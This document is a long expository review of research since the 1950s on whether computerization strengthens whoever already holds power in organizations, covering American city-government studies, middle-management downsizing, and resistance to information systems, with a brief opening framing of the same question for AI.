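# Does deployed AI reinforce whoever already holds organizational power?

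## What the question means, and what was predicted before 1975

Governments and large companies in the United States began using digital computers in the early 1950s, and by the end of the decade people who studied management were arguing over who would gain power from them. Some expected top managers to gain, while others expected the technicians who ran the machines or elected politicians to. Later writers hoped workers and citizens would. People have had the same argument about almost every new kind of computing since, from the mainframe to the personal computer and the internet. The argument is about computerization, which means an organization's adoption of computers and software and the changes in work that come with it.

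Researchers who checked the forecasts in city halls and firms often found instead that the computer had helped whoever already held the most power. The reinforcement thesis is the general claim that computing strengthens the existing pattern of power in an organization, whether one office holds that power or several share it. The incumbent is whoever held the stronger position before the technology arrived, which can be an official, a layer of management, a firm or a government.

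The question returned with AI because AI can do work that managers and rulers have always needed other people to do. Generative models produce text, code or images on request, and AI agents carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction. If needing other people's cooperation kept the powerful in check, whoever controls the AI may escape that check. In the most extreme version of this worry, someone uses AI to carry out a coup.

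### Power over what, and over whom

In this debate, power means influence over decisions. In 1967, the economist Anthony Downs defined power shifts as "gains in one person's decision-making effectiveness made at the expense of another person's". Later researchers adopted this definition, which Kraemer and Dutton (1979) quote in *The Interests Served by Technological Reform*.

Most of the difficulty is in the second half of that definition. Suppose a city installs a new budget system. The head of the parks department used to wait weeks for spending figures and now gets them the same day, so she plans better and makes a better case for her budget. But the city manager, the professional administrator an elected council hires to run the city, now has the same figures for every department and can see that parks underspends all winter and then rushes to spend what is left before the year closes.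 The department head has gained in absolute terms because she does her job better, but she has lost relative to the manager because until now only she knew about the rush. Both could truthfully tell a researcher that the system had helped. This example is invented, but Kraemer and King (2003) report in *Information Technology and Administrative Reform* that computerized accounting often forced finance directors and department heads to reveal long-established practices that fell short of professional standards.

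The parks department and the city manager are contending inside one organization. Organizations also contend with their rivals, and with the workers and citizens who depend on them. We can infer little about one of these contests from the result of another. A computer could leave the balance between a mayor and the departments unchanged while strengthening city hall against the people it taxes and polices. Kraemer and Dutton studied only the inside of city governments and called their work only suggestive about the general public. Governments' choices of what to buy are one source of evidence about the public. In *The Political Character of Computerization in Service Organizations*, Kraemer and Kling (1985) sorted the computer applications of American cities and counties by purpose. About two thirds supported the government's own administration, and only about 12 percent served the public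 directly without exerting much control over it.

Entrenchment means that the present holder of a position becomes harder to displace, while concentration means that fewer people or firms hold power or market share. A newcomer that drives out a dozen old firms concentrates a market without entrenching anyone, at least at first. If eight department heads in a city each use their own computer to fend off the mayor, they entrench themselves without concentrating power. The reinforcement thesis is about entrenchment, and it implies concentration only where power was already concentrated.

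### What would count as evidence

To show that a computer system shifted power, a researcher has to find out who controlled the system, who used it, whose influence over decisions changed, and what would have happened without it. The early studies rarely established all four.

Control of computing decisions is the authority to choose which systems an organization buys, what they do and who may use them. It matters because the same budget software can send its reports to the department head, the manager or both. Use matters because an unread report influences no one, so Kraemer and Dutton treat use as necessary for a power shift, though perhaps not sufficient.

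Changes in influence are much harder to observe, and researchers have mostly asked people about them. Dutton and Kraemer (1977), in *Technology and Urban Management*, sent questionnaires to the chief executives of the larger American cities and counties and used the executives' perceptions as their main measure of computing's effects. A city manager who believes that the computer has increased control over the departments may well be right, but the departments' views are also needed.

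An organization that centralized after it bought a computer may have been centralizing anyway. A single visit cannot show whether it was, and Kraemer and Dutton conceded that they had observed a years-long process at only one point in time.

### The forecasts

In 1958, the *Harvard Business Review* published "Management in the 1980's", the forecast that later writers kept arguing with. In it, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler argued that top managers had left many decisions to the levels below them because information reached the top slowly. Computers would deliver the information quickly and handle routine decisions, leaving only the exceptions to executives. Companies that had decentralized would therefore recentralize, and top managers would take over more of the planning and creative work. Some middle management jobs would rise in status and others would sink, and the line between top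 and middle management would harden. Kraemer and King describe the predicted shape as an hourglass in place of the old pyramid, with most middle managers gone, though it took decades to establish what actually happened to them.

This prediction of concentration at the top assumes that executives wanted the information and could use it. John Dearden of the Harvard Business School doubted that computers would provide it. *The Impact of EDP on Management Organization and Managerial Work* (Myers, 1965), a review of roughly the first decade of electronic data processing, reports his view that computers suited operational jobs such as production scheduling but would do little for the budgetary controls top managers use to steer a company. He thought the problem with those controls lay in how companies collected their data, which faster processing would not fix. Myers called this a minority view.

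Writing about urban data systems in 1967, Downs applied the question to city government and distinguished two kinds of payoff. As *Payoffs from Computerization* (Northrop, Kraemer and colleagues, 1990) summarizes the distinction, technical payoffs are things like more available information and more efficient operations, while "power payoffs" are changes in the relative influence of different groups. Downs expected city planners and budget officials to favor centralized data systems, in part because such systems would give them control over information that the operating departments relied on, and so some of those departments' power. He also asked which groups controlled computing, because they were the ones likely to gain. This reasoning is close to the reinforcement thesis, though Downs still had particular winners in mind.

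Many people thought technicians would gain the most power. They argued that only technicians understood what the machines could do, so technicians would design and run the systems and gain more control over decisions. In local government, this meant a new kind of planner who knew statistics and simulation models rather than zoning. The sociologist Ida Hoos attacked the premise in *Information Systems and Public Planning*, using cases from welfare, criminal justice and land use. She questioned whether "information experts" were the best people to design and control public systems, and whether their skills would transfer to any field. She was equally doubtful that more information leads to better decisions.

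Others expected computers to shift no power at all, a view Kraemer and Dutton trace to the political scientist Alan Westin and the computer scientist Rob Kling. On this view, printouts were crude and often conflicted, and a politician who disliked one could ignore it. Kraemer and Dutton later sorted the expectations about who would gain into five hypotheses and tested them in 42 cities.

### The first case studies

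The earliest evidence came from companies. Myers summarizes a thesis by a student named Chabot on a manufacturer of consumer durables that supplied spare parts through 25 depots. Before 1960, clerks at each depot posted the day's receipts and shipments, and the depot manager could tell a dealer at once whether a part was in stock. Then the company moved the inventory onto a computer at the home office, and the depots sent in about 80,000 cards a day. The home office now knew the stock levels first, and depot managers waited at least five working days for the totals from each day's cards. The depots lost 25 supervisory posts and the home office gained three.

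The depot managers did get more reliable performance reports in return. Previously, they had controlled their own reports, suspected their colleagues of distorting theirs even more, and had little idea where they really stood. The computer's reports were riskier to fudge, and the depots came to value them after a transition period. This is a fairly clear case of absolute gain with relative loss. It is weaker evidence about cause, because Chabot noted that the company was already moving toward centralization for other reasons, though the computer had made the move much easier.

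A companion thesis by Langstaff covered eight major companies and found no clear trend toward centralized decisions. In banking, senior officials no longer had to review investment decisions, because junior officials could rely on the computer's analysis. Elsewhere, a company president phoned a foreman directly to ask about a variation in a daily computer report. Better information reduced senior oversight in the first case and increased it in the second. Managers at another of the companies thought decisions would move downward "if top management will show restraint".

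Researchers favored life insurance for these studies because insurers process little except information and had bought computers early. George Delehanty, a colleague of Myers, studied ten of these companies. Where he could get figures, the number of middle managers had risen rather sharply while total employment grew slowly, the reverse of the 1958 forecast. Heads of computing were moving up, and one had reached the third-highest position in his company, which gives some support to the prediction that technicians would gain power. Delehanty saw no trend in who made the important decisions. His later explanation was that hardly anyone below the very top of these firms had ever made decisions of much significance, so there was nothing to recentralize.

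Whisler also studied life insurers, and the results he published in 1970 were closer to the forecast he had made with Leavitt. He found that computers had removed some levels of management and tightened superiors' control over subordinates. Dutton and Kraemer, reading his results together with earlier work, add that control tightened most near the bottom, between supervisors and clerks, a point the forecast had not stressed. Whisler's and Delehanty's findings on the same industry may differ partly because of timing. Delehanty studied some companies in the middle of conversion, when they were appointing second managers to work beside those who could not adapt, which temporarily raised the number of managers.

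Another result from 1970 contradicted the forecast. In *Automation, Size, and the Locus of Decision Making*, the sociologist Sheila Klatzky had expected automation to move decisions back to the top, but she found a strong effect in the opposite direction. In her explanation, automation takes routine problems off the lowest supervisors, which gives them time for decisions that used to go up to their superiors. Those superiors then have time for decisions from the level above them, and so on up to the director. On this account everyone's job grows, including the director's, so the finding does not show that the director lost anything.

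These studies all looked inside organizations, but Westin and Michael Baker studied how computers affected the people whose records were kept. Their *Databanks in a Free Society* (1972) came out of a three-year project under the National Academy of Sciences. According to Westin's summary in Computers and Automation (1973), a trade magazine, the staff visited 55 of the most advanced computer-using organizations, including the FBI's crime information center and the Bank of America, and received survey replies from more than 1,500 others. Many people feared that computers would lead organizations to collect more intrusive data, merge separate files and share them more widely. This had not yet happened in the overwhelming majority of the places the staff visited. Organizations had mostly kept their old rules when they moved to computers. People who already had a right to see and challenge their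 records kept it, and computers made things neither better nor worse for those who had no such right. The most sensitive material was often still on paper.

Westin still concluded that computers had strengthened organizations, though these findings seem to support the deflationary view. Files were now more complete and current, and answers came back faster. He wrote that computers had arrived "to augment the power of organizations" just when many Americans had stopped trusting them. An agency that can do more with its files gains power over citizens whose rights stay the same, even if no rule changes. The project could not measure how much power agencies had gained, because it studied record-keeping practices and did not track who won disputes between citizens and agencies.

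Kenneth Laudon's *Computers and Bureaucratic Reform* (1974) dealt with the political functions of urban information systems. "Reform" refers to the American effort, since the turn of the century, to break the party machines and hand city administration to professionals. Later researchers drew different lessons from the book. Kling and Scacchi (1982) list it among the careful studies in which the expected benefits of automation did not come easily. Dutton and Kraemer draw on it for the idea that reform-minded managers would see what computing could do for them and take charge of it, while managers of the older political kind would leave it alone. Kraemer and King cite it as evidence that computing reinforced whatever structure of authority was in place. Professional managers gain power in Dutton and Kraemer's reading, whereas in Kraemer and King's it is whoever is already in charge. Both readings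 lead to the same prediction in a city that professional managers already run, so distinguishing them requires fieldwork in cities where an elected mayor or the departments have the upper hand.

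## City governments in the 1970s: the studies behind the reinforcement thesis

Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, did fieldwork in 42 cities in 1976, although power was not their original subject. Their project grew out of a $30 million federal program to help cities adopt computers. Six cities won awards, and the program sent a team to the losing cities to explain the choice. Kraemer recalls in *Rob Kling Remembered* (2004) that the team found some of the losers were doing better with their computers than the winners. He suggested studying why, but the answer could have threatened the program, and the study did not go ahead. The National Science Foundation later paid for a broader study of computing in American cities.

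*An Analytical Overview of Urban Information Systems in the United States* (Kraemer and King, 1977) describes how researchers first sent questionnaires to 713 city and county governments, about three quarters of which replied, and then visited a few dozen cities. They wanted to tell officials which computing policies worked, so they picked cities that differed in how advanced their computing was, how much of it they had and how they organized it. They treated the form of government as a background condition that officials could not change in the short run. The cities they visited therefore did not necessarily differ in who held power.

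American cities were still a good place to study power. Most do similar work, such as policing, fighting fires, collecting revenue and paying staff, but under different constitutions. A hired manager runs a council-manager city, while voters elect the chief executive of a strong-mayor city. In large cities, departments often have considerable political independence from the chief executive. By the mid-1970s, more than 90 percent of cities with over 50,000 people were using computers, so the researchers could compare the effects of similar systems where different people were in charge.

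### What chief executives reported

Dutton and Kraemer used the first round of questionnaires, which the project sent in the spring of 1975 to all 403 cities of at least 50,000 people and all 310 counties of at least 100,000. They expected top managers to gain control over subordinates, legislators and citizens wherever computers supplied those managers with information. They called this "management-oriented computing". The information could be as simple as a list of city employees ranked by salary, which any payroll system can produce. Data processing managers told them that one such list had revealed that police officers filled the top places, which alerted officials to a problem of fair pay.

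To measure management-oriented computing, the researchers asked chief executives how often departments gave them computer-generated reports and how often their staff used computer-generated information in their own reports. They scored the answers from 0 ("never") to 4 ("very often") and averaged each executive's two scores. About 43 percent of the executives received computer-generated reports often or very often, while at least a quarter seldom or never did.

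Executives with high scores also tended to believe that computers had improved their decisions, reduced costs and staff, and given supervisors more control. Some of them may simply have liked computers, so Dutton and Kraemer adjusted for each executive's general support for computing. After the adjustment, the link with costs and staffing disappeared, while the links with decisions and control weakened but remained. None of these beliefs was related to how much computing a government did, as measured by how early it had started, how much it spent and how many applications it ran.

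These answers are weak evidence that computers increased the executive's own power. The question about control asked whether computers had changed the relationship between supervisors and staff within departments, so the answers show little about the chief executive's control over those departments. The score and the beliefs also came from the same person. Rob Kling, the project's computer scientist, distrusted the replies from the start. Kraemer recalls that the executives were uniformly positive, and that Kling thought they were repeating the popular press because they did not know what their staffs were going through. When Kling interviewed people who said they liked computers, he kept asking why, and what they disliked, until Kraemer sometimes felt he was "badgering the witness". Kraemer later came to think Kling was right to press, because people can answer a second or third question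 quite differently from the first.

Dutton and Kraemer also tried to explain why some executives received so much more computer information than others. Their explanations together accounted for only a small part of the variation. The best predictor was the executive's own support for computing. Executives also received more where top managers decided on the expansion of computing, and where departments did not design their own applications. More advanced technology made no appreciable difference, and neither did putting the computer in a unit under the chief executive. The reform structures of American city government, such as a hired manager and nonpartisan ballots, correlated only weakly with how much information executives received. The correlation was 0.17 in cities, or about 3 percent of the variation, and 0.08 in counties. These results give weak early support to the idea that deciding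 what a computer does matters more than being in charge of the machine.

### Five hypotheses and 42 cities

Kraemer and Dutton could hardly learn from questionnaires to chief executives that someone else had gained power, so they used the city visits to test five hypotheses, each starting from a guess about who controls computing.

The bureaucratic hypothesis, which is close to what they had argued two years earlier, is that professional administrators control computing and use it to manage their subordinates and win over elected officials. This would give more power to the city manager in a council-manager city, and usually to the director of finance or of the budget in a strong-mayor city. The technocratic hypothesis is that technicians control computing and the new planners gain power. The old-style hypothesis is that the elected mayor and council gain power. They have formal authority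 over everyone else, and can use computers to watch the bureaucracy and cut costs, or more directly to send campaign mail and study how people vote.

The other two hypotheses predict no single winner. According to the pluralist hypothesis, administrators, technicians and politicians all have a say in computing decisions, so all of them gain. According to the reinforcement hypothesis, the winner depends on who controls computing, which varies from city to city. It predicts that managers gain in council-manager cities, mayors in strong-mayor cities, and departments and planners where the departments run their own affairs. The reinforcement hypothesis also predicts shared gains, but only where officials already share power.

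Six investigators, including Kraemer and Dutton, did the fieldwork. They spent about three person-weeks on each city, usually working in pairs, interviewing officials and reading records. They then wrote a history of the city's computing and scored each kind of official as having gained influence, lost it or been unaffected. When two investigators disagreed on a score, they went back to the history to decide it.

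They also recorded how officials used data banks, which held facts about the city's people and economy, and operational systems, which held the government's own records of spending, staff and workloads. Officials used both less than the forecasts had implied. Planners used the data banks the most, but any given kind of official made general use of them in only about 10 percent of the cities. Managers used the operational systems the most, and in about half of the cities they generally used them to monitor departments, make decisions and document their positions. The differences between kinds of official were often small, though, and where one kind used computers heavily, the others usually did too.

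Computing had changed the influence of at least one official in about 80 percent of the cities. At least one official had gained influence in 54 percent of them, and at least one had lost it in 27 percent. Planners and top managers each gained in about 27 percent of the cities, mayors in 19 percent, and department heads in 18 percent. Only the councils lost influence more often than they gained it, losing in 20 percent of the cities and gaining in 5 percent, or about two cities.

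Officials reported that councils used computing for planning about as much as managers did, averaging 41 on the project's scale against the managers' 42, so ignoring computers does not explain the councils' losses. Dutton and Kraemer's earlier paper offers a likely reason for the losses. Executives and their staffs received computer-generated information considerably more often than legislators did, and used it to justify their decisions to the legislators. The figures did not have to be good, because a manager could often satisfy a council with a simple number showing that a program was needed or was working.

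These percentages are hard to reconcile with Downs's definition of a power shift, in which one person gains at another's expense. If somebody gained in 54 percent of the cities, somebody lost in 27 percent, and only about 80 percent had any change, then almost no city had both a winner and a loser. Taken at face value, the scores include many gains for which the investigators saw no matching loss. Some of these may have been absolute gains that hid a relative loss, like the parks director's.

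### Why the pattern mattered more than the averages

The averages alone fit the pluralist hypothesis best, since nearly every kind of official gained power somewhere and none gained it in most places. But very different situations can produce the same averages. Suppose the manager, the mayor and the planners each gain power in ten of 40 cities. If they all gain in the same ten, computing helps them together there, as a pluralist would expect. If they gain in thirty different cities, each of those cities has a single winner, and we need to know what determines who it is.

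Kraemer and Dutton found that one official's gains were largely independent of other officials' gains in the same city, although heavy use by one group did go with heavy use by the rest. The independence of the gains counts against the pluralist hypothesis, but it does not show that each city had only one winner.

They then compared the winners with the structure of each city. Computing tended to give more influence to mayors in strong-mayor cities and to managers in council-manager cities. In larger cities, it tended to shift influence from the top manager to planners and departments, who already had more autonomy there. Managers were also less likely to gain where mayors and councils had more say in computing decisions. Only the reinforcement hypothesis predicted that the winner would vary with the city in this way. The result also bears on the disagreement over Laudon's book, because professional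 managers gained mainly where they were already in charge, not everywhere, as city reformers had hoped.

The departments' gains in large cities are the opposite of what Leavitt and Whisler had forecast for companies, so these findings are not evidence that computers centralize power. The reinforcement thesis predicts that where several offices share power, the computer will help each of them keep its share. If one office used the computer to take over from the others, that would count against the thesis as much as a dominant city manager losing power would.

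The evidence for the pattern is fairly weak. Twenty-seven percent of 42 cities is only about 11 cities with a gain, and dividing those by form of government leaves very few of each kind. The investigators also knew what kind of city they were in when they scored it. After days of watching a mayor run the city government, an investigator may readily believe that the computer helped the mayor too. Finally, the investigators observed each city only once. The project's plan included a third phase that would have helped with this by following five to ten governments over time.

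### Soviet planners and European cities

Kraemer and Dutton looked for the same pattern outside American cities. They noted that Westin had found no sign of information specialists displacing the traditional managers of government, and they drew on Hoffman's work on computing in the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union was the classic case for people who expected technicians to take over, because its planned economy seemed to need experts who could process enormous amounts of information. Hoffman concluded in 1977 that information technology was "not likely to alter the fundamental characteristics of the Soviet political system" and that party leaders would use computers to pursue the goals they already had.

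The Soviet case matters because power there was distributed so differently than in American cities. If computers strengthen the existing distribution of power, they should help a single party keep control in Moscow and help independent departments stay independent in a large American city. Hoffman's conclusion fits the Soviet part of that prediction, and Kraemer and Dutton credit Hoffman's work with the general idea that computing seldom takes power from those who already control a government. However, the conclusion is partly a forecast, and the survival of party rule does not show that computers helped it survive.

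They also cited comparisons of local government computing in different countries. American systems were relatively fragmented, while German and Scandinavian ones were more integrated and centralized, matching how each country governed itself. This is good evidence that governments fit computers to their existing structure, but weaker evidence about power, since a centralized government can buy a centralized system without anyone gaining or losing influence.

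### Which public services got computers

In *The Political Character of Computing Developments*, Kling and Kraemer (1981) addressed the public's side of the question, which comparisons among officials leave out, by looking at what governments chose to computerize. They contrasted a view they called managerial rationalism, in which governments would use computers to provide services directly and give citizens more choices, with reinforcement politics, in which governments would use them for routine administration and to control their own departments and groups such as welfare recipients.

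Kraemer and Kling's fuller version of the argument began with a list of 264 applications that at least one local government had used. They sorted these by whether they served the public directly or supported administration, and by how much control they gave officials over citizens or employees. The full list was their baseline. A government that picked applications at random would have roughly the same mix, so a large departure from it suggests a preference. The average city had 31 of the applications and the average county had 32.

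| Kind of application | Share of the 264 available | Share of those governments chose |
|---|---|---|
| Direct service, high control over citizens | 20% | about 20% |
| Direct service, low control over citizens | 19% | 12% |
| Administration, high control over employees | 21% | about 17% |
| Administration, low control over employees | 40% | 51% |

Local governments bought computer systems for routine record-keeping and calculation, and passed over applications that would have served people without controlling them. Nearly all the larger governments had computerized their accounts, while about 20 percent of local governments had computer support for libraries and parks. About 72 percent of cities had at least one police system. Just over half of all police systems supported patrol and detective work, and the rest supported other police activities such as crime prevention and community relations.

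The figures support the claims about control less well. Governments bought systems for controlling citizens roughly in proportion to how many were available, but proportionally fewer for controlling their own employees. Kraemer and Kling reply that administrators could get the information they needed for control as a by-product of routine systems, as the salary list shows. They also counted every application equally, although administrative systems tend to be larger, so the table probably understates how much computing went to administration.

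The applications a city bought varied somewhat with who ran the computer. In the 142 cities where the finance department ran it, 7.6 percent of applications provided direct services with little control. In the 59 cities with an independent computing department, the share was 10.3 percent. The gap was smaller in counties. The reinforcement thesis predicts a difference in this direction, but cities that care most about their accounts may also be more likely to put the finance department in charge of the computer.

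In the late 1960s and early 1970s, federal grants helped cities build police systems, data banks for planners, and systems that referred people to social services. When the grants ended, local governments did not keep up their support for the planning and referral systems, but they kept investing in computing that matched their usual priorities, which the grants had not changed.

This does not necessarily mean that officials were acting against the public. Kling and Kraemer acknowledge that citizens had historically wanted basic services, thrift and law enforcement from their local governments, and computing helped to provide them. We can infer a city's priorities from what it buys, but not whether residents lost any influence over city hall.

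### Is the thesis a tautology?

*Computers and Politics* (1982), by Danziger, Dutton, Kling and Kraemer, brought the group's results together. They had already written many separate papers, and Kraemer recalls that they chose reinforcement politics as the book's theme and then applied it to the analysis in each chapter. This is an ordinary way to write a book, but the chapters are therefore not independent tests of the thesis.

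Agre (2002), in *Real-Time Politics*, summarizes the book from the outside. Political contests shaped how cities designed and set up their computers, and the computers then affected who had power, mostly in ways that left the existing distribution in place. The book called computing a "conservative technology", but it did not claim that nothing changed. Early mainframes came only in large, expensive blocks, whereas minicomputers promised to decentralize computing. New software for managing information also raised hopes of running a city as one integrated whole. The available technology could therefore affect the contest between a city's center and its departments, even if local politics decided how the city used it.

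As a remedy, the book proposed letting more of the public take part in decisions about local government computing. This follows from its diagnosis, since computing will serve more people if more people control it. But the same diagnosis implies that the officials who would have to share control benefit from keeping it.

A more basic objection is that the thesis may be close to a tautology. Controlling a technology partly means being able to make it serve your purposes, so the people who control it can be expected to gain. If researchers also judged who was in control by who had gained, no result could contradict the thesis.

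Kraemer and Dutton largely avoided this problem. They measured who was in charge by each city's form of government and by asking two or more people in each city how often various officials had a major say in computing decisions. Neither measure depended on who had gained influence, so their results could have counted against the thesis, for example by showing that managers gained most in strong-mayor cities.

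The thesis's second claim, that the people who already hold power will keep control of the computers, is easier to get wrong. The technocratic hypothesis contradicted it. Planners gained power in about 27 percent of the cities, at least as often as managers did. Kraemer and Dutton attribute this to the independence planners already had in large cities and to the growing importance of planning as cities competed for federal grants. That may be right, but if planning was becoming more important anyway, some of the gain they credit to the existing power structure came from a change in that structure.

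The city councils are harder to explain. In a council-manager city, the council hires the manager and has the formal authority. If formal authority makes someone the incumbent, the councils' losses count against the thesis. Kraemer and Dutton instead look at actual influence, and argue that decades of reform had already made professional administrators strong enough to shape new technology to their advantage. If so, the councils were already losing influence before computers arrived, and computers only added to the loss. To test this, someone would have had to measure the councils' actual influence before their cities bought computers, but every city in the sample already had them.

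Agre, writing about the internet two decades later, makes the related criticism that the reinforcement model describes outcomes, not causes. It predicts that the basic structure of power will stay the same, and it is so coarse that an organization can change a great deal inside and still count as unchanged. Agre argues instead that technology amplifies forces already at work in an institution. People use a new tool to pursue goals they already had, but those goals often conflict, and amplifying all of these forces at once can upset a balance that had held for years. On this view, the Irvine findings could be correct for 1976 without being a safe guide to the same cities in later years.

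Nearly all the direct evidence for the reinforcement thesis came from one group of colleagues working with shared data, so it needed a larger test by other means, which a later study of 155 cities provided. The investigators found no gain for anyone in 46 percent of the cities they visited, and Kraemer and Dutton described the shifts found elsewhere as subtle and limited. These findings could also give a good deal of support to the simpler view, held by Westin and the early Kling, that computers hardly affected power.

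## Middle managers, personal computers and e-government, 1983 to 2006

When the Irvine researchers did their fieldwork in 1976, a city usually had one expensive computer, and somebody had to ration its use. Personal computers then spread through offices, and the web later connected governments to the public. If computing had favored the people in charge only because mainframes were scarce, it should have stopped favoring them once computers were cheap. Much of the evidence concerns middle managers, whose jobs Leavitt and Whisler had expected computers to eliminate.

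### Fewer middle managers, or more?

By the late 1980s, the American business press was blaming computers for the loss of about two million middle management jobs, but research findings were mixed. Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers*, reviewed sixteen studies, of which seven pointed to fewer middle managers and nine to more. Ida Hoos had interviewed office staff from keypunch operators to top managers and found that computers merged middle managers' jobs and substantially reduced their number. But when a shoe manufacturer computerized its merchandising and production planning, its clerical staff shrank by 17 percent and its managerial staff grew by more than 22 percent.

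The evidence on both sides was imprecise. Only eight of the sixteen studies directly examined the number of middle managers. The rest covered who made decisions or how managers' jobs had changed, and the reviewers inferred the effect on the number of managers. They counted a study of eight organizations in five countries as evidence for fewer managers, although most of those organizations had not changed their formal structure. Only one of the seven studies on that side defined "middle manager".

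Pinsonneault and Kraemer thought the evidence for more managers was somewhat stronger, but they doubted that adding up studies would settle the question. A study of 110 New Jersey manufacturers by the sociologist Peter Blau and colleagues suggested a better approach. Decisions tended to move down to local managers when companies kept their computers in the plants or divisions, and up when they kept them at head office.

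Pinsonneault and Kraemer explained this by what each group wants from a computer. Top managers want to cut costs and to depend less on middle managers, who can withhold or slant information. Replacing some middle managers with a computer system helps with both. Middle managers' pay and standing depend largely on the size of the units they run. When they control computing, they can use it to bring in staff and equipment, and to hand off routine work so they have more time for decisions that are hard to automate.

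It also matters what middle managers do all day. Someone who mostly passes reports up and instructions down is easier to replace than someone who makes difficult judgments, and organizations that make their decisions at the top tend to have more managers of the replaceable kind. Combining the two conditions gives four predictions about what computing will do to the number of middle managers:

| | Most decisions made at the top | Most decisions made lower down |
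|---|---|---|
| **Top managers control computing** | Clear decrease | Small decrease |
| **Middle managers control computing** | Small increase | Clear increase |

In every case, the direction of the change depends on who controls computing. Pinsonneault and Kraemer emphasized this control partly because of the 1979 city results.

Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1997), in *Middle Management Downsizing*, surveyed 155 city governments. Computing was associated with fewer middle managers in cities that centralized authority and with more in cities that did not. Pinsonneault and Kraemer concluded that the effect depended fundamentally on who controlled computing decisions and whose interests they served, and also on the middle managers' roles.

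This is a stricter test of the reinforcement thesis than the 1979 study, because counting a city's managers takes much less judgment than scoring who gained influence. The survey also covered more than three times as many cities, and its authors published their predictions four years before the results. Several plausible outcomes would have contradicted those predictions. If computers simply replaced middle managers, the number of managers should have fallen in both kinds of city. If computers simply made more work for them, it should have risen in both. If computers hardly mattered, as Westin and the early Kling had thought, computer use and the number of managers should have been unrelated in both. Opposite effects in different organizations would also explain why thirty years of studies had disagreed.

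But this was still a survey, and the cause could run the other way. Middle managers may control a city's computers because they were already numerous and strong. The number of managers is also an imperfect measure of their power. Managers who lose their jobs lose influence, but a city can also hire more managers and let each of them decide less.

### Top managers who waited

The survey cannot show when top managers use computers against the people below them. Pinsonneault and Kraemer's 1993 review also included a case study of a gas company they called Energy Inc., which they chose because its top managers controlled both computing and most other decisions. The company was regulated by the government and held more than 95 percent of its market until 1986. Then the government deregulated the industry, competitors arrived and profits fell.

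The company responded by having more people report to each department head and giving the heads computer systems to help them cope. One system gave the head of operations direct access to manufacturing data that the appliance section's middle managers had looked after. Two years later, the company laid those managers off. Between 1988 and 1991, the number of middle managers fell from 173 to 155, while total employment rose from 1,318 to 1,397.

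Most of the systems that made these cuts possible had been running for years before deregulation, but top managers had not used them to eliminate jobs. Pinsonneault and Kraemer concluded that executives need some outside pressure before they use computers to cut jobs. Control of computing therefore gave Energy Inc.'s executives the option to make cuts, and before they did, we could easily have mistaken their restraint for evidence that computers had no effect.

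Pinsonneault and Kraemer (2002) found something similar in *Exploring the Role of Information Technology in Organizational Downsizing*, which followed two Californian cities from 1985 to 1995. "New City" invested heavily in computing, while "Old City" fell behind. Hired managers ran both cities, and in both the head of computing reported directly to the city manager. The study therefore cannot show what happens when someone other than the city manager controls the computers, but it has the observations over time that the 1976 fieldwork lacked.

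New City's computing budget rose from $610,000 in 1985 to about $2.5 million in 1990. The number of middle managers also rose, from 88 to 101, although the 1993 predictions imply that it should have fallen, since the city manager controlled computing. (The paper gives 113 for 1990, but that appears to count the staff of a merged department twice.) Then a recession and cuts in state funding reduced the city's revenue per resident by more than 30 percent, and by 1995 only 69 middle managers were left. The number of operations employees also fell in those years, but by a much smaller percentage.

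The city manager used a new budget system during the cuts. Middle managers and administrative services staff had previously assembled the city's budget by hand. The new system let department heads see and control their own figures directly, and it let the city manager watch every department's spending continuously. Both benefited, but the manager benefited more. The manager called the system "a tool that helped me to downsize and negotiate budgets" and used it to eliminate two positions. The manager also hoped the remaining employees would take the message "You could be next" from the cuts.

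Old City also cut staff, with little help from computers, and did so more crudely across all its departments. Computing therefore did not cause the cuts in either city, though it helped New City's manager choose where to make them. Control of computing in New City did not change between the years of growth and the years of cuts, so it cannot explain the timing of the cuts, which money explains much better.

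### Accountants, plants and hospitals

People who lose power often fight back, though these studies mostly treat them as passive. In *Power, Politics and MIS Implementation*, Markus (1980) studied what such people did in two manufacturing companies. Markus's 1983 article of the same title became a standard reference on why people resist management information systems (MIS).

One of the companies, which Markus called Golden Triangle, made chemicals and energy products. Accountants in each division had kept their own records and sent the corporate accountants summaries. The divisional accountants had a good deal of discretion over these summaries, so they could explain anything unusual before headquarters or their own general manager saw it. In 1975, the company introduced a financial system that put every transaction into one database under the corporate accountants' control. The divisional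 accountants still typed in the data, but the corporate accountants could now analyze a division's performance whenever they liked.

The corporate accountants were delighted. One division kept its old ledgers alongside the new system for two years, until someone took them away. Whenever the figures differed, the division insisted the ledgers were right. An accountant in another division wrote angry memos, and complained in 1977 that the system was "running people rather than people utilizing the system".

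The system was slow and awkward, and the divisions did most of the data entry, so they had reasons to dislike it besides their loss of control. Markus therefore looked at what happened after the company fixed most of the technical problems. A year later, the divisional accountants had grudgingly accepted the system for taxes and balance sheets but still resisted using it to analyze the profits of their own products. This is fairly good evidence that they objected to losing control as well as to the inconvenience.

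In the other company, two plants received the same production planning system. The Athens plant cast machine parts and scrapped about 40 percent of them. The Capital City plant, which finished the parts, had to wait for unpredictable deliveries. The system would let Capital City and division headquarters see Athens' progress. Capital City adopted it eagerly, while Athens first ignored it and then entered outdated data. Headquarters set a six-month deadline, then brought in a programmer who rerouted Athens' data, and finally a manager whom colleagues called "the fixer". According to *Implementation Politics* (Markus, 1981), Athens eventually gave in.

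Both cases support the claim that people judge a system by how it affects their influence, but they give less support to the claim that computing leaves the distribution of power unchanged. Golden Triangle was a decentralized company where corporate accountants gave divisions only broad guidance, so the system strengthened headquarters at the expense of people who had previously had more control over financial data. Defenders of the thesis could answer that headquarters was the real incumbent because it had formal authority. But Kraemer and Dutton had given little weight to formal authority when they explained the city councils' losses.

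Markus also suggested that computing so often helps superiors because people resist losing power to a superior less than losing it to a peer, since they regard a superior's power as more legitimate. If so, a system that strengthens the hierarchy should survive more often than one that upsets it, even if organizations try both equally often. Two companies are too few to establish this, and Athens resisted its own headquarters for several years.

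Expertise can matter as much as rank. In 1986, the sociologist Stephen Barley described two Massachusetts hospitals that had installed identical CT scanners. Radiologists, who are doctors, had traditionally told the technologists who ran their machines what to do. At one hospital, the technologists understood the new scanner better than most of the radiologists did. The radiologists found this embarrassing and increasingly left the technologists to run the scanner themselves. At the other hospital, the radiologists knew more about the technology and kept more of the decisions. Both hospitals had the same scanner and ranked radiologists above technologists, so neither the scanner nor the formal hierarchy explains why the technologists gained more control at the first hospital. They gained it because the radiologists there needed their knowledge.

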